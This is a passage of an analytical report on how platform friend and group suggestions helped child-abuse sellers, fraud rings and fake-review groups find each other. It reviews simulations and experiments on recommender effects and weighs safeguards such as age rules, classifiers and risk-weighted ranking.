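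The researchers thought Snapchat did less to create networks because people used it mainly for private messages. They wrote that this kind of content "does not appear to proliferate" on TikTok. Horwitz and Blunt give no count of sellers for either platform, so these comparisons are weaker than the one with Twitter. Stamos said that buyers found sellers on Instagram and then moved to Telegram to arrange payment and receive the files. Instagram could therefore connect buyers with sellers without holding the illegal material, which its image-matching software might have caught.

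### What happened after removals

Instagram generally penalised accounts rather than the people behind them. Sellers listed back-up accounts in their profiles to tell followers where to go after a removal, a method that works without an algorithm. Stamos said a seller could also open a new account and reconnect with accounts that had not been removed, and Instagram would then promote the new account to the rest of the network. He called this a "self-healing effect" and argued that Meta needed to remove the whole network at once.

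Brian Levine, who directs the Rescue Lab, checked some of the remaining sellers after Instagram's first round of removals. Viewing even one of them still brought suggestions for new sellers. Horwitz and Blunt concluded that Instagram's suggestions were helping to rebuild a network that its safety staff were trying to dismantle. The check supports this, but it doesn't distinguish sellers who had come back from those the staff had missed. Meta said it was still building systems to prevent such recommendations.

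Stanford Internet Observatory repeated part of its study that September. *An update on the SG-CSAM ecosystem* reports 162 likely sellers and 70 likely buyers on Instagram, and 81 sellers on Twitter. It describes the network as resilient. The drop from 405 sellers on Instagram does not show that the market had shrunk, because the researchers gathered most of the new data in a week. They could not tell how many of the accounts came from the original network. They started from hashtags and then checked whom each seller followed, so the retest did not measure suggestions.

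The Journal's follow-up story five months later, carried by To Vima as *Meta is struggling to boot pedophiles off Facebook and Instagram*, also covered Facebook groups. Meta had set up a task force by then, but Facebook still suggested more groups sexualising children to test accounts that had viewed public ones. Meta took down groups about chloroforming women after the Journal reported them. Within two weeks, Facebook's "Groups You Should Join" feature was suggesting a group with 1,800 members about chloroforming children.

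One group that celebrated incest had 200,000 members. The Journal attributed the rapid growth of such groups partly to Facebook's suggestions, though it had no figures on how members had joined. Thiel said that the groups Stanford had reported to Meta were easy to rank by how many members they shared, and that the top-ranked ones were "overwhelmingly problematic". Facebook could therefore have used overlapping membership to find groups it should remove, as it could have with the disguised boogaloo groups.

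### Stolen cards and hacked accounts

Brian Krebs, an American journalist who covers cybercrime, spent about two hours in April 2018 searching Facebook for fraud groups. His news site, KrebsOnSecurity (2018), reports that he found almost 120 private groups with more than 300,000 members in total. Nearly all advertised their business in their names. Groups in the largest category sold or used stolen payment cards, and those in the next largest took over other people's accounts. On average, the groups had been on Facebook for two years. Krebs searched mostly in English and ignored groups with fewer than 25 members, so he probably missed many.

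Krebs found these groups by searching and did not test Facebook's suggestions. An anonymous reader commented that they had investigated such groups for an employer from a personal account, and that all the groups Facebook then suggested to them were about scams and bank fraud. Nobody can verify the comment, but security researchers reported something similar a year later.

In *Hiding in plain sight*, Munshaw and Schultz of Talos, Cisco's security research division, describe 74 Facebook groups with about 385,000 members in total. Some of the groups had lasted up to eight years. Members traded bank and card details, logins and tools for sending spam. The total probably counts many people more than once, because someone who buys stolen cards in one group has good reason to join others.

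The Talos researchers also began with keyword searches. They found that once they had joined one or more groups, Facebook's algorithms would "often suggest similar groups" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Sure Is Easy to Find a Cybercriminal Group to Join on Facebook*). Popken (2019), in *Facebook connected users to black markets*, adds that after the researchers joined groups about cheating in video games, Facebook suggested groups that advertised more serious cybercrime.

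The second observation is more troubling because a teenager looking for game cheats has not asked where to buy stolen cards. But Popken doesn't make clear whether the researchers used a fresh profile or one that had already visited fraud groups. Craig Williams, a director at Talos, thought the algorithm was picking up keywords the groups had in common, though shared members could produce the same suggestions.

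The researchers also found that Facebook could suggest a fraud group to the friends and relatives of people who joined it. They did not report how many suggestions they saw or compare them with those shown to an ordinary profile. It is also unknown how many posts led to a sale, or how many of the sellers were defrauding their customers. At least one spammer seems to have been genuine, since a screenshot he posted matched phishing emails that Talos had found elsewhere.

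In a second article that April, KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reported that some of the fraud groups had re-established themselves within hours of Facebook removing them. Krebs flagged them through the ordinary complaints form, and about two days later Facebook replied that they broke no rules. When he named one on Twitter, it disappeared within minutes. By the following year, many had re-emerged under similar names with the same members, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2019). Axios' *City-sized Facebook hacker markets shut down* (2019) noted that many of the groups Talos found had names identical or similar to those on Krebs's list.

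Facebook deleted the groups Talos had reported and stopped their administrators from creating new ones, but NBC News still found active groups with the same or nearly the same names. A familiar name lets old members find a new group by searching for it. Popken writes that Facebook's suggestions can also help groups fill up again, and SecureWorld makes the stronger claim that Facebook helps cybercriminals reconnect after removals. Neither gives evidence of how members of a replacement group arrived.

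### Fake reviews

In a typical fake-review scheme, a shopper buys a product on Amazon, posts a five-star review, and gets a refund from the seller. Sellers need a constant supply of ordinary shoppers willing to do this, and they find them in Facebook groups. *Exposed* (2019), by the British consumer organisation Which?, examined six products promoted in such groups and found that 92% of the products' reviews gave five stars.

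In June 2019 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) urged Facebook to act after finding 26 of these groups. CMA's *Fake and misleading online reviews trading* makes clear that the regulator was not alleging that Facebook had allowed the trade intentionally. Walsh, in *Facebook still flooded with fake review groups, warns Which?*, then followed ten groups through July. Their combined membership rose from 85,647 to 105,669 in 30 days, an increase of 23%. (The article gives nearly 19%, apparently because it divided by the later figure.)

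Similar groups "regularly appeared" on the "suggested for you" page of the account the investigators used. But Walsh suspected that the groups had grown because Facebook was closing others and their members were moving. Some administrators also listed alternative groups in case Facebook shut theirs down. Administrators could have moved the regulars while suggestions brought in newcomers, but the membership figures can't show how much each contributed.

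Facebook promised the CMA in January 2020 that it would get better at finding and removing such groups. Which?'s *Facebook failing to stop the trading of fake reviews* (2020) still counted at least 82,000 posts in a month, and found administrators telling members which words to avoid. After intervening again, the CMA announced in April 2021 that Facebook had removed another 16,000 groups. Facebook also agreed to make the groups harder to find through its search tools and to suspend or ban people who repeatedly created them. The published list of commitments does not mention suggestions, although Which? had reported them in 2019. Faster removals would reduce suggestions indirectly, since Facebook can't suggest groups it has removed.

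In 2021 and again in 2023, Which? found more groups by typing obvious phrases into Facebook's search bar. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Which? blasts Facebook and Twitter over fake review factories* describes the 2021 searches, and Walsh's *Facebook fake review groups targeting Amazon, Google and Trustpilot* describes the 2023 searches. By 2023, Facebook displayed a fraud warning for one abbreviated search phrase but not for the plain English version. Neither investigation reports whether Facebook suggested further groups.

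| Investigation | Groups | Members | How investigators found the groups | Did they report suggestions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krebs, 2018 | Almost 120 | Over 300,000 | Search | No |
| Talos, 2019 | 74 | About 385,000 | Search | Yes, after joining groups |
| Which?, 2019 | 10 | 105,669 | Not fully described | Yes, regularly |
| Which?, 2021 | 18 | Over 200,000 | Search | No |
| Which?, 2023 | 14 | Over 62,000 | Search | No |

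Which? estimates that the review groups it reported between 2018 and 2023 had at least 1.16 million members altogether. The membership totals do not show whether the trade was growing or shrinking, because each investigation looked for different things and stopped at a different point.

### Abuse material and fraud compared

The evidence that suggestions helped the trade is much stronger for abuse material than for fraud. On Instagram, researchers used test accounts to see what the system suggested after one view and after a few follows. Levine saw the same behaviour after Meta had begun removing accounts, and the Journal later saw it in Facebook groups. Meta told the Journal that it was working to stop its systems from recommending potentially paedophilic adults to one another.

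The evidence on fraud comes from two brief observations from 2019, by Talos and Which?, when both were mainly investigating the groups themselves. Neither had a reason to invent the suggestions, which are what we would expect from a system that relies on shared members and interests. But these observations cannot show how often Facebook made such suggestions, or whether it still does.

Suggestions may also have made less difference to fraud. Krebs found almost 120 groups in only two hours by searching for obvious words, so a determined buyer could have found them without suggestions. Suggestions probably mattered more to people who were not looking for fraud, such as the members of game-cheating groups. Sellers of abuse material often changed their vocabulary, which made search less reliable and suggestions more useful, although Stanford's researchers still found hundreds of sellers by starting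 with the right terms.

We don't know what share of customers arrived through a suggestion in either case. Meta could have worked this out for the Instagram sellers' 22,000 followers if it had kept records of where each follow began.

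## What experiments and simulations show about whole networks

Test accounts can show that a platform introduced buyers to sellers, but not what the network would have looked like without those introductions. The same people might have met a year later anyway, in which case suggestions only make connections form sooner. Or suggestions might connect people who would never have met, replacing friendships they would have made instead. In that case, suggestions change the network's structure, and switching them off would do more than delay a harmful community.

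Simulations let researchers run the same invented network with and without suggestions, which no platform can do with its real users. Field studies involve real people but seldom allow such a direct comparison. Most of this research is about politics and uses two easily confused terms. Polarization is how far apart people's opinions are, while segregation is the extent to which people link only to those who agree with them.

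### What shared friends do to a simulated network

*Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (Santos, Lelkes and Levin, 2021) models what happens when a platform suggests connections between people who already share many friends, regardless of their opinions. *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) extends the model so that suggestions can also depend on opinions. If opinions get no weight, the extended model reduces to the earlier one.

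Everyone in the model has an opinion on a single topic, negative for one side and positive for the other. In each round, every user in turn receives one suggestion, accepts it and drops an existing friend at random. The chance that the system suggests user $j$ to user $i$ is:

$$S_{ij}=\frac{[c_{ij}(1-2\epsilon)+\epsilon]^{\eta}}{\sum_{k}[c_{ik}(1-2\epsilon)+\epsilon]^{\eta}}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the number of friends users $i$ and $j$ share, and the sum covers everyone who is not yet a friend of $i$. The noise term $\epsilon$ gives people who share no friends with $i$ a small chance of being recommended. The exponent $\eta$ controls how strongly the system favours people with more shared friends.

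When everyone has swapped a friend, all users update their opinions at once:

$$x_i^{\text{new}}=\gamma x_i+\frac{K}{k_i}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\tanh(\alpha x_j)$$

User $i$ has $k_i$ friends, the set $N(i)$. Dantas Franco and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so an opinion fades by 1% a round if nobody reinforces it. They set $K$, the strength of social influence, to 0.1 and $\alpha$ to 0.3. The tanh function limits how much influence an extreme friend can have, and with these settings opinions must stay between −10 and 10.

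Suppose Maya's opinion is 1 and her four friends' opinions are 2, 3, −1 and −1. The system can suggest Theo, who shares two friends with her; Uma, who shares one; or Vic, who shares none. If the noise is 0.01, their chances of being suggested are as follows.

| Candidate | No preference for shared friends (η = 0) | Proportional preference (η = 1) | Strong preference (η = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theo | 33% | 66% | 89% |
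| Uma | 33% | 33% | 11% |
| Vic | 33% | 0.3% | About 1 in 9 million |

Maya gets Theo, whose opinion is 3, as a new friend and happens to drop one of the friends whose opinion is −1. Her opinion then goes from 1 to 1.032. If she had kept her old friends, it would have gone to 1.007. The difference is tiny, but the researchers ran their simulations for 1,200 to 3,000 rounds.

With these settings, everyone ends up agreeing if the network is connected and either stays fixed or changes at random. Lasting division must therefore come from the way the network changes, which depends mostly on the suggestions. Santos, Lelkes and Levin found that when suggestions favored people with shared friends, they produced networks in which opinions could easily polarize. Nobody in their model avoids disagreement, so they called the result "inadvertent echo chambers". In an article for the University of Amsterdam,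 they wrote that current systems probably suggest people who share many friends.

In the extended model, suggestions based mainly on opinions usually split the network into two groups of about the same size, while suggestions based mainly on shared friends broke it into one tightly connected majority and many small opposing communities. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) reports a similar result from a simpler model, in which connecting to friends of friends led to many disconnected pieces instead of the usual two. The extremist and criminal groups on Facebook look more like small, closed communities on the edge of a large majority than like two rival political camps.

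But suggestions based mainly on shared friends split the population only when the preference for shared friends was strong. A proportional preference (η = 1) or a weaker one did not split it. Giving shared friends a little weight even helped hold together a population that matching by opinion would have split.

The rule about dropping friends also matters, because Facebook doesn't delete an old friend whenever a user adds a new one. The researchers justify the rule on the grounds that people have limited attention, which is reasonable if a link stands for regular conversation. On a real platform, though, members of a small community would probably keep some neglected links to people outside it, and those links could still bring in recruits.

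### How much depends on the starting network

Cinus and colleagues compared four recommenders: one that used only people's immediate neighbours in the graph, one that used personalised PageRank, one that used Twitter's SALSA method, and an idealised one that matched people by opinion. Each simulated network had 400 people and about 5,500 follows, and the researchers ran 500 simulations for every combination of recommender and starting conditions. Each accepted suggestion replaced an old follow chosen at random. The recommender stopped after about 2,200 recommendations, or 40% of the number of follows.

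The simulations used two models of how opinions change. In one, a user who interacts with someone with similar views moves a fifth of the way towards that person's opinion. In the other, users try to establish a fact, such as whether a new drug works, by sharing the results of their own trials.

The starting networks differed in how often people held the majority view of their community and in how separate the communities were. All four recommenders strengthened echo chambers when people mostly agreed with their own community but still had many links to other communities. When people did not initially agree with their community, the recommenders had only a small effect and sometimes weakened echo chambers. When the communities were already well separated, PageRank and SALSA could weaken echo chambers, because they sometimes suggested people from distant parts of the network.

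The table gives the results for PageRank at the four extremes. The echo-chamber score is the correlation between users' opinions and the average opinion of the accounts they follow. The polarization score measures how rarely a random walk through the network crosses from one side of the debate to the other. Both scores run from −1 to 1. Each cell gives the change under the two opinion models, with the fact-finding model first.

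| Starting network | Change in echo-chamber score | Change in polarization score |
|---|---|---|
| Little agreement within communities, many links between them | −0.04 and −0.03 | +0.13 and +0.13 |
| Little agreement within communities, few links between them | −0.04 and −0.02 | +0.03 and +0.02 |
| Much agreement within communities, many links between them | +0.02 and +0.08 | +0.13 and +0.13 |
| Much agreement within communities, few links between them | −0.01 and 0.00 | +0.03 and +0.02 |

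The paper calls some of the reductions in echo chambers large, but at these extremes none is greater than 0.04, and the increases are also modest. In the first row the two scores move in opposite directions, so whether PageRank made things better or worse depends on which score you use.

When users tended to drop the accounts they disagreed with, instead of dropping accounts at random, the increases of 0.02 and 0.08 in the third row became 0.42 and 0.76. Which old links users drop can therefore matter far more than the recommender. In the comparison runs without a recommender, nobody made or dropped any links, so the experiment shows how a recommender changes a network that would otherwise stay fixed. It doesn't show how much a recommender adds to the friendships people would have made by themselves.

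*Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization* (Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet, 2021) started from real Twitter networks and also found mixed results, with some ways of recommending accounts increasing polarization and others reducing it.

A young extremist scene probably resembles the third row, where all four recommenders strengthened echo chambers. Its members agree with one another but still have old classmates and colleagues among their friends. Suggestions have less effect once the scene has cut itself off.

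### Communities that close before opinions diverge

*Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) examined the order in which segregation and polarization develop. It simulated 500 users who each followed about 15 others, with opinions spread evenly between −1 and 1. At each step, a user reads posts from the accounts they follow and up to ten recommended posts, ignores any that differ from their own opinion by 0.45 or more, and shifts their opinion towards the average of the rest. The user may then unfollow somebody they disagree with and follow whoever wrote a recommended post they agree with. Finally, the user writes a new post or reposts one they liked.

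A simulation study compared two recommenders under 1,024 combinations of settings, with 36 runs of each. One recommender chose posts whose opinions were closest to the user's, and the other chose recent posts by people who shared the most network neighbours with the user. When users changed their opinions and connections at similar rates, matching by opinion tended to segregate the network before opinions had moved far apart, while matching by shared neighbours more typically polarized opinions first.

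How quickly users changed their minds also mattered. With random recommendations, making them ten times slower to do so was enough to reverse the order, because they then had time to rearrange whom they followed before their opinions moved.

Networks that segregated first almost always ended in agreement without reposting, but a substantial share ended up polarized with it. The segregated networks were also tightly knit. When segregation came first, matching by opinion left 7% more closed triangles than matching by shared neighbours, even though the second method looks for people who would complete a triangle.

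If real communities behave like this, a group could become isolated while its members still held fairly ordinary views. A filter for extreme posts would find little at that point, and by the time it found something, the members might have few outside connections left. But the simulated users only follow people they agree with, so the model builds in some of the segregation it measures. It also recommends posts, with new follows as a by-product, so it tests People You May Know less directly than the other simulations do.

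### When platforms changed their suggestions

Who to Follow, which Twitter introduced in 2010, sped up follower growth most for popular accounts. Su and colleagues found that accounts with at least 100,000 followers began gaining new followers about 50% faster than before, while most smaller accounts gained them roughly 15% faster. If the suggestions had only sped up existing growth, we would expect similar increases for all accounts.

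Part of the explanation is that very popular accounts had been growing more slowly in percentage terms, by only about 0.1% a day compared with about 0.3% for moderately popular ones. A system based on friends of friends suggests accounts roughly in proportion to how many followers they have, so it might add 0.05% a day to every account's follower count. That would raise the growth rate of very popular accounts by half and that of moderately popular ones by a sixth. Users were also more than three times as likely as average to accept a suggestion when it was for one of the most popular accounts.

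The feature changed the network's shape mostly by sending people towards celebrities rather than into obscure circles. It also made the network more closely knit. The share of new follows that closed at least one triangle rose from 72% to 75%, and the median number of triangles closed by a new follow rose from five to seven. The rise in the share was small because most follows already closed a triangle, but nearly every suggested follow did. Su and colleagues caution that some of these follows would probably have happened later without the feature.

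Randomised experiments give firmer evidence. *Recommendation systems on social networks* (Su, 2018) describes one on Who to Follow that "drastically influenced the social networks of individual Twitter users". In experiments in 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn gave more than 20 million members different versions of People You May Know and followed what happened to them afterwards. Some versions suggested more people who shared many contacts with the member (strong ties), and others suggested more people who shared few (weak ties). Members formed about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs during the experiments.

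The researchers counted a connection as having helped someone find work if they later joined a company where the contact already worked. When strength was measured by the number of contacts two people had in common, moderately weak ties helped most. Having more contacts in common raised the chance of a job up to about ten and lowered it after that. When strength was measured by how often two people messaged each other, the weakest ties helped most.

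LinkedIn chose at random who saw which version, so the differences cannot be due only to some people liking to network more than others. Changing the suggestions changed who connected with whom, and those connections affected where people worked. An ordinary correlation in the same data wrongly suggested that strong ties mattered more. A study that only compared criminals who had many suggested contacts with criminals who had few could mislead in a similar way.

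The experiment did not measure effects on crime. But weak ties are useful because they bring information from outside a person's own circle, which someone looking for a supplier of stolen cards needs as much as someone looking for a job. Suggestions that create weak ties may therefore do harm, as well as those that connect people within tightly knit groups.

A suggestion shown to one user also changes the connections of others. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* that, for this reason, even randomised experiments are often biased when they simply compare users who get a feature with users who do not. In their simulations, suggesting friends of friends at first made the number of connections per person more equal but later made it much less equal, so a short test would have shown the opposite of the later effect.

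*Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* also reports that the effects could persist after the researchers turned suggestions off, partly because the added links influenced which connections people later made on their own. In these simulations, at least, suggestions did more than speed up changes that would have happened anyway.

### A dense but politically mixed network on Twitter

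During the 2022 US midterm elections, Duskin and colleagues tested on Twitter whether suggestions lead people into like-minded circles where they see more falsehoods. Their results supported only part of this simple explanation.

The researchers created 20 automated accounts, each of which first followed one Democratic or Republican candidate for the Senate. Half then followed accounts that Who to Follow suggested, usually four to six twice a day. The other half ignored the suggestions and followed people whom their existing friends had retweeted. Each account stopped adding people once it followed as many as a typical real follower of the same candidate. The researchers also examined 928 real followers of the candidates.

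The table shows the averages. Density is the share of possible follows among an account's friends that exist. The last column is the share of the friends' tweets in election week that were about false or misleading election stories.

| First account followed | How the network grew | Density | Friends who leaned towards the candidate's party | Tweets about false or misleading stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
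| Democrat | Twitter's suggestions | 0.18 | 41% | 0.076% |
| Democrat | Friends' retweets | 0.07 | 51% | 0.065% |
| Democrat | Real users' choices | Not measured | 47% | 0.11% |
| Republican | Twitter's suggestions | 0.19 | 20% | 0.21% |
| Republican | Friends' retweets | 0.13 | 79% | 0.74% |
| Republican | Real users' choices | Not measured | 43% | 0.62% |

Twitter's suggestions produced denser networks, with a larger share of mutual follows. These networks looked like echo chambers in structure, but they were the most politically mixed of all, especially for accounts that began with a Republican. Two of those accounts ended up following more left-leaning than right-leaning users. Accounts that began with a Republican were also far less exposed to false stories if they took Twitter's suggestions than if they followed their friends' retweets. For accounts that began with a Democrat, exposure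 was slightly higher with Twitter's suggestions.

Popularity may explain some of the political mix. The typical account that Twitter suggested had hundreds of thousands of followers, while the typical account found through retweets had fewer than 30,000. Famous accounts attract followers from both parties, and many of these accounts rarely post about politics. Similarly, David Thiel noticed that Twitter's suggestions around sellers of abuse material soon moved on to popular accounts such as the NBA's.

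The audit used only 20 accounts, five in each group, and one was suspended before the end. The accounts never posted or liked anything, and they accepted every suggestion, which real users don't do. Twitter has also changed a lot since 2022. Most importantly, every account started with a mainstream politician, so the audit doesn't show what Twitter would have suggested to someone who started with a neo-Nazi.

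The audit shows that density and political agreement don't always go together. Members of a fraud ring need to know and vouch for one another, but they don't have to vote the same way, so the ring might look diverse by the audit's political measure.

Diverse suggestions can also cause problems. Duskin and colleagues describe a simulation by Tommasel and Menczer, based on data about COVID-19 misinformation, in which algorithms that prioritized diverse connections recommended more people who spread misinformation. The choice of algorithm mattered more when those people were already well connected. A likely reason for the increase is that suggestions from outside a user's own circle sometimes include people from a harmful one. Santos, Lelkes and Levin found that linking people who share few friends moderated opinions when some users responded to opponents by softening their views and others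 by hardening them. Both results could be right, since diverse suggestions may make the average user more moderate and still introduce a few people to someone dangerous.

### How an average can miss a few hundred people

*Consensus or conflict?*, a 2026 review of research on recommender systems, found no uniform link between recommenders and polarization. It found more evidence about the conditions thought to lead to polarization, such as seeing a narrow range of views, than about changes in what people believe. Measures of opinion or political segregation don't record the harmful actions considered here, such as planning an attack, abusing a child or selling stolen cards. The studies also leave out group recommendations, which can put a newcomer in touch with thousands of people at once.

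Even a relevant measure could miss these harms if researchers averaged it over all users. A hypothetical platform with 10 million users who have 200 friends each has a billion friendships. Suppose 300 of those users want to trade stolen cards. At first each is friends with two of the others, so the group has 300 internal friendships out of a possible 44,850, a density of 0.7%. If friend suggestions then raise each member's number of friends in the group to 60, the group has 9,000 internal friendships and a density of 20%.

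Each of the 300 sellers could reach two colleagues before and can now reach 60. That adds 8,700 friendships to the platform's billion, which raises the average user's friend count from 200 to 200.002, a change too small to show up on a chart of the whole network.

Measures of opinion have the same weakness. Dantas Franco and colleagues define polarization as the standard deviation of everyone's opinions. If polarization starts at 3 on their scale, and 300 of the 10 million users move from a strong opinion of 5 to the maximum of 10, it rises only to about 3.0004. If suggestions also made everyone else very slightly more moderate, the measure would fall, and the platform could truthfully report that its suggestions had reduced polarization.

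Instagram's figures show that results can depend heavily on which users researchers count. If one adult in 1,000 were a groomer, and minors made up 27% of the suggestions to that groomer and exactly 7% of those to each other adult, the average for all adults would be 7.02%. Meta's staff could see the difference only because they had already identified a set of groomers and looked separately at the suggestions those accounts received.

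Simulations have the opposite problem, because their networks are too small. Cinus and colleagues modelled 400 people and Zhao and colleagues modelled 500, while Stanford's researchers found 405 accounts selling abuse material on Instagram alone. A simulation with about as many people as one criminal network cannot show how such a network forms among millions of people.

An ordinary experiment might not find the group either. If the platform withheld friend suggestions from a random 1% of its users, it would pick about three of the 300 card traders. Those three would still appear in the suggestions shown to the other 297, who could send them requests, so even their own networks might hardly change. To see the effect, the platform would have to choose entire clusters at random, withhold suggestions from everyone in them, and compare them with similar clusters that still received suggestions.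 It would also have to measure what happened in the worst few clusters instead of averaging over all of them.

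## Changing what the suggestions optimise

A platform could keep 300 card traders apart by turning off friend suggestions, but its other users would lose the suggestions too. Narrower remedies require more information. A rule about age requires both users' birth dates, a filter requires a judgement about each account or group, and an objective that covers the whole network requires an estimate of the harm a cluster of people might do. With more information, a platform can keep more of the harmless suggestions, but it also has more chances to be wrong.

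### Fixed rules about pairs

One rule is never to suggest a minor to an adult who is neither their friend nor their follower, or that adult to the minor. The system can apply this during candidate generation, before any model scores the pair. Nobody has to judge whether the adult is dangerous, so the rule covers an offender's new account as well as harmless adults such as grandparents. With accurate ages, it would have prevented Instagram from suggesting 2 million minors to groomers, because the groomers would not have been following those minors already. A system has no reason to suggest an account that the user already follows.

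But the ages on accounts are often wrong. A man who registers as a 15-year-old gets past the rule, and a girl of 12 who claims to be 19 loses its protection. The rule also blocks suggestions between classmates when one of them turns 18. A platform could allow suggestions between people born within two years of each other, but an offender of 18 or 19 could use this to meet younger teenagers. An exception for people with friends in common would be as weak as Snapchat's Quick Add rule once one child had accepted an abuser as a friend.

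The rule also has to cover groups. If Facebook suggests the same gaming group to a man of 40 and a boy of 13, they can meet there even if it never suggests them to each other.

Other pair rules can use facts that a platform already has. If a woman unfriends a violent partner, the system could permanently stop suggesting the two to each other, however many friends they still share. The platform would need no information about the violence. This rule would not help the psychiatrist's patients, because they had never been friends with each other on Facebook.

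### Filters on accounts and groups, and the base rate

Two card traders may both be adults who have never met, so rules about age or past friendships won't stop a platform from suggesting them to each other. A suggestion filter could, but a person or system has to identify the traders first. How often a filter is wrong depends heavily on how rare offenders are.

Suppose a platform has one million adult users, of whom 1,000 are offenders. Its classifier flags 90% of the offenders and 1% of everyone else.

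| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other adults | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All adults | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged accounts, or about 8%, belong to offenders. The classifier wrongly flags 1% of innocent people, but there are 999 innocent people for every offender.

If the platform banned everyone the classifier flagged, 9,990 innocent people would lose their messages, photographs and contacts, and perhaps a business. If it only stopped suggesting minors to flagged users and flagged users to minors, most of those innocent people would never notice, and the same 900 offenders would lose a way of finding children. The filter restricts about 11 innocent people for each offender, so it is worth using if the harm it prevents per offender is more than 11 times the harm it does to each person wrongly flagged.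 That condition is easy to meet when the harm is a few missing suggestions. A ban would prevent more abuse, because an offender who gets no suggestions can still search, but it would also harm innocent people far more.

A platform can use two thresholds. Suppose that at a stricter setting the classifier catches only half of the offenders but wrongly flags just one innocent adult in 10,000. It would then flag about 600 accounts, of which 500 (83%) belong to offenders. That is few enough for staff to check before banning anyone.

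Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020), in *Friend or Faux*, describe a system that includes the base rate in its formula. They developed it with Facebook to find new fake accounts from the people to whom those accounts send friend requests and from who accepts. The part that uses the choice of recipients is:

$$p=\frac{\pi\prod_j r_j^{F}}{\pi\prod_j r_j^{F}+(1-\pi)\prod_j r_j^{R}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the account is fake, and $\pi$ is the estimate of that chance before the account has sent any requests. For each recipient $j$, $r_j^F$ is the chance that a fake account would choose that person, and $r_j^R$ is the chance that a real one would.

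Suppose an account sends requests to three people, and a fake account is twice as likely as a real one to choose each of them. The three requests multiply the odds that the account is fake by eight. If 5% of accounts are fake, roughly Facebook's figure for monthly active users in 2019, the chance that this one is fake rises to 30%. If one account in 1,000 is fake, the chance rises to only 0.8%.

Given one fake account and one real one that had each sent only a few requests, the full system gave the fake the higher score more than 90% of the time. But Breuer and colleagues could train it on reliable labels for most of Facebook's active users. No platform has labels like that for child abusers or card traders, because platforms have never caught most of them.

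Filters on groups can combine many weak flags on individual members. With the classifier in the table, an ordinary group of 200 adults would have about two flagged members. It would be extremely unlikely to have 30 by chance, even though most individual flags are wrong. This reasoning fails if the classifier makes the same mistake about similar people, since they also tend to join the same groups.

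### Risk scores for pairs

Sometimes a suggestion is dangerous because of the particular pair of people it would connect. An adult may behave normally with other adults and be a threat only to children, so a filter that removed him from all suggestions would block more than necessary. A system that scored the risk of each pair could block only the dangerous suggestions.

*Risks of Friendships on Social Networks* (2012), an early attempt to score would-be friends, was about privacy. A new friendship can reveal information to the new friend's own friends, so the researchers estimated how much each friend raised or lowered the risk from strangers connected through that friend. If a friend raised the risk, the researchers advised avoiding all of those strangers. A friend-of-friend recommender would instead treat the shared friend as a reason to suggest them.

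Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi (2025), in *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users*, tested a more developed system on Pigg Party, a Japanese chat application where most players are teenagers. Their model used two weeks of messages, visits, comments, follows and likes to predict which players would break rules related to grooming the next day. They used the model's probability for each relationship to estimate each player's risk of offending and of becoming a victim. Players who went on to break the rules scored higher than players who did not in 87% of comparisons. The share of flagged players who were offenders also depends on how common offenders are, so it need not be 87%.

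Banning players who had not yet broken a rule would have been unfair, so the application instead sent a message to at most 200 players a day, the 100 most likely to offend and the 100 most likely to be victims. Everyone got the same text because the model could not always distinguish offenders from victims. For example, a child persuaded by an abuser to send a photograph has broken the rules but is also the victim. The message warned players that their behaviour resembled that of people who had been in trouble before, and reminded them not to arrange meetings or share contact details or images.

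The researchers ran this as a randomised trial for 138 days in 2022, with about 12,800 high-risk players in each group. The messages reduced rule-breaking and victimisation for 12 weeks among players with female avatars, but had limited effect on players with male avatars. Players who got the messages used the application about as much as the others, so the messages don't seem to have driven people away.

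Takano and colleagues tested warnings, not changes to suggestions. Their model could also learn from what two players had already said and done together, which a friend recommender can't do when it scores people who have never interacted. The recommender could use each person's history with similar people, such as whether children have blocked or reported the adult, but a new account would have none.

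### An objective that includes risk

A platform could also put harm into the ranking objective. If $S$ is the set of suggestions it might show, a general version is:

$$J(S)=\sum_{(u,v)\in S}p_{uv}\,b_{uv}-\lambda\,E\big[R(G+A)-R(G)\big]$$

The first part is the expected value of accepted links, where $p_{uv}$ is the chance that a link forms between $u$ and $v$, and $b_{uv}$ is the value of that link. The second part is the expected increase in risk, where $G$ is the current network, $A$ is the set of new links that form, and $R$ measures the harm the resulting clusters are likely to do. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much value the platform will give up to avoid a unit of risk.

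In the earlier example, the two candidates to suggest to the seller of stolen card numbers were an old classmate, with a score of 0.12, and a fellow seller, with a score of 2.4. The chance of a link with the fellow seller was 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The classmate would come first if the added risk from that link, multiplied by $\lambda$, exceeded (2.4 − 0.12)/0.16, or about 14 messages. Someone at the company would therefore have to choose $\lambda$, the number of messages a fraud is worth, and leaving out the risk term is equivalent to setting it to zero.

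The added risk of one link is hard to estimate when the harm depends on several. Suppose Sam steals card numbers, Tess prints the cards and Jonas withdraws the cash. Together they could steal $100,000, but none of them can do it without the others. If Sam meets Tess first, their link adds no risk and the link between Tess and Jonas adds all $100,000. If Tess meets Jonas first, the reverse is true. We could average over both orders and assign $50,000 to each link, but a cluster with 20 links has about 2.4 quintillion possible orders to average over. The platform would also have to know that these three people, unlike most groups of three friends, were going to commit fraud.

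Gehlot, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Minimizing Perception Gap in Social Networks*, give a mathematical example of the same problem. Their perception gap measures how far the opinions in each person's circle differ from the average opinion in the whole network. In one small network, adding a particular link raises the gap by 0.25, or lowers it by 0.25 if another link is already there, so no fixed score for that link could be right in both cases.

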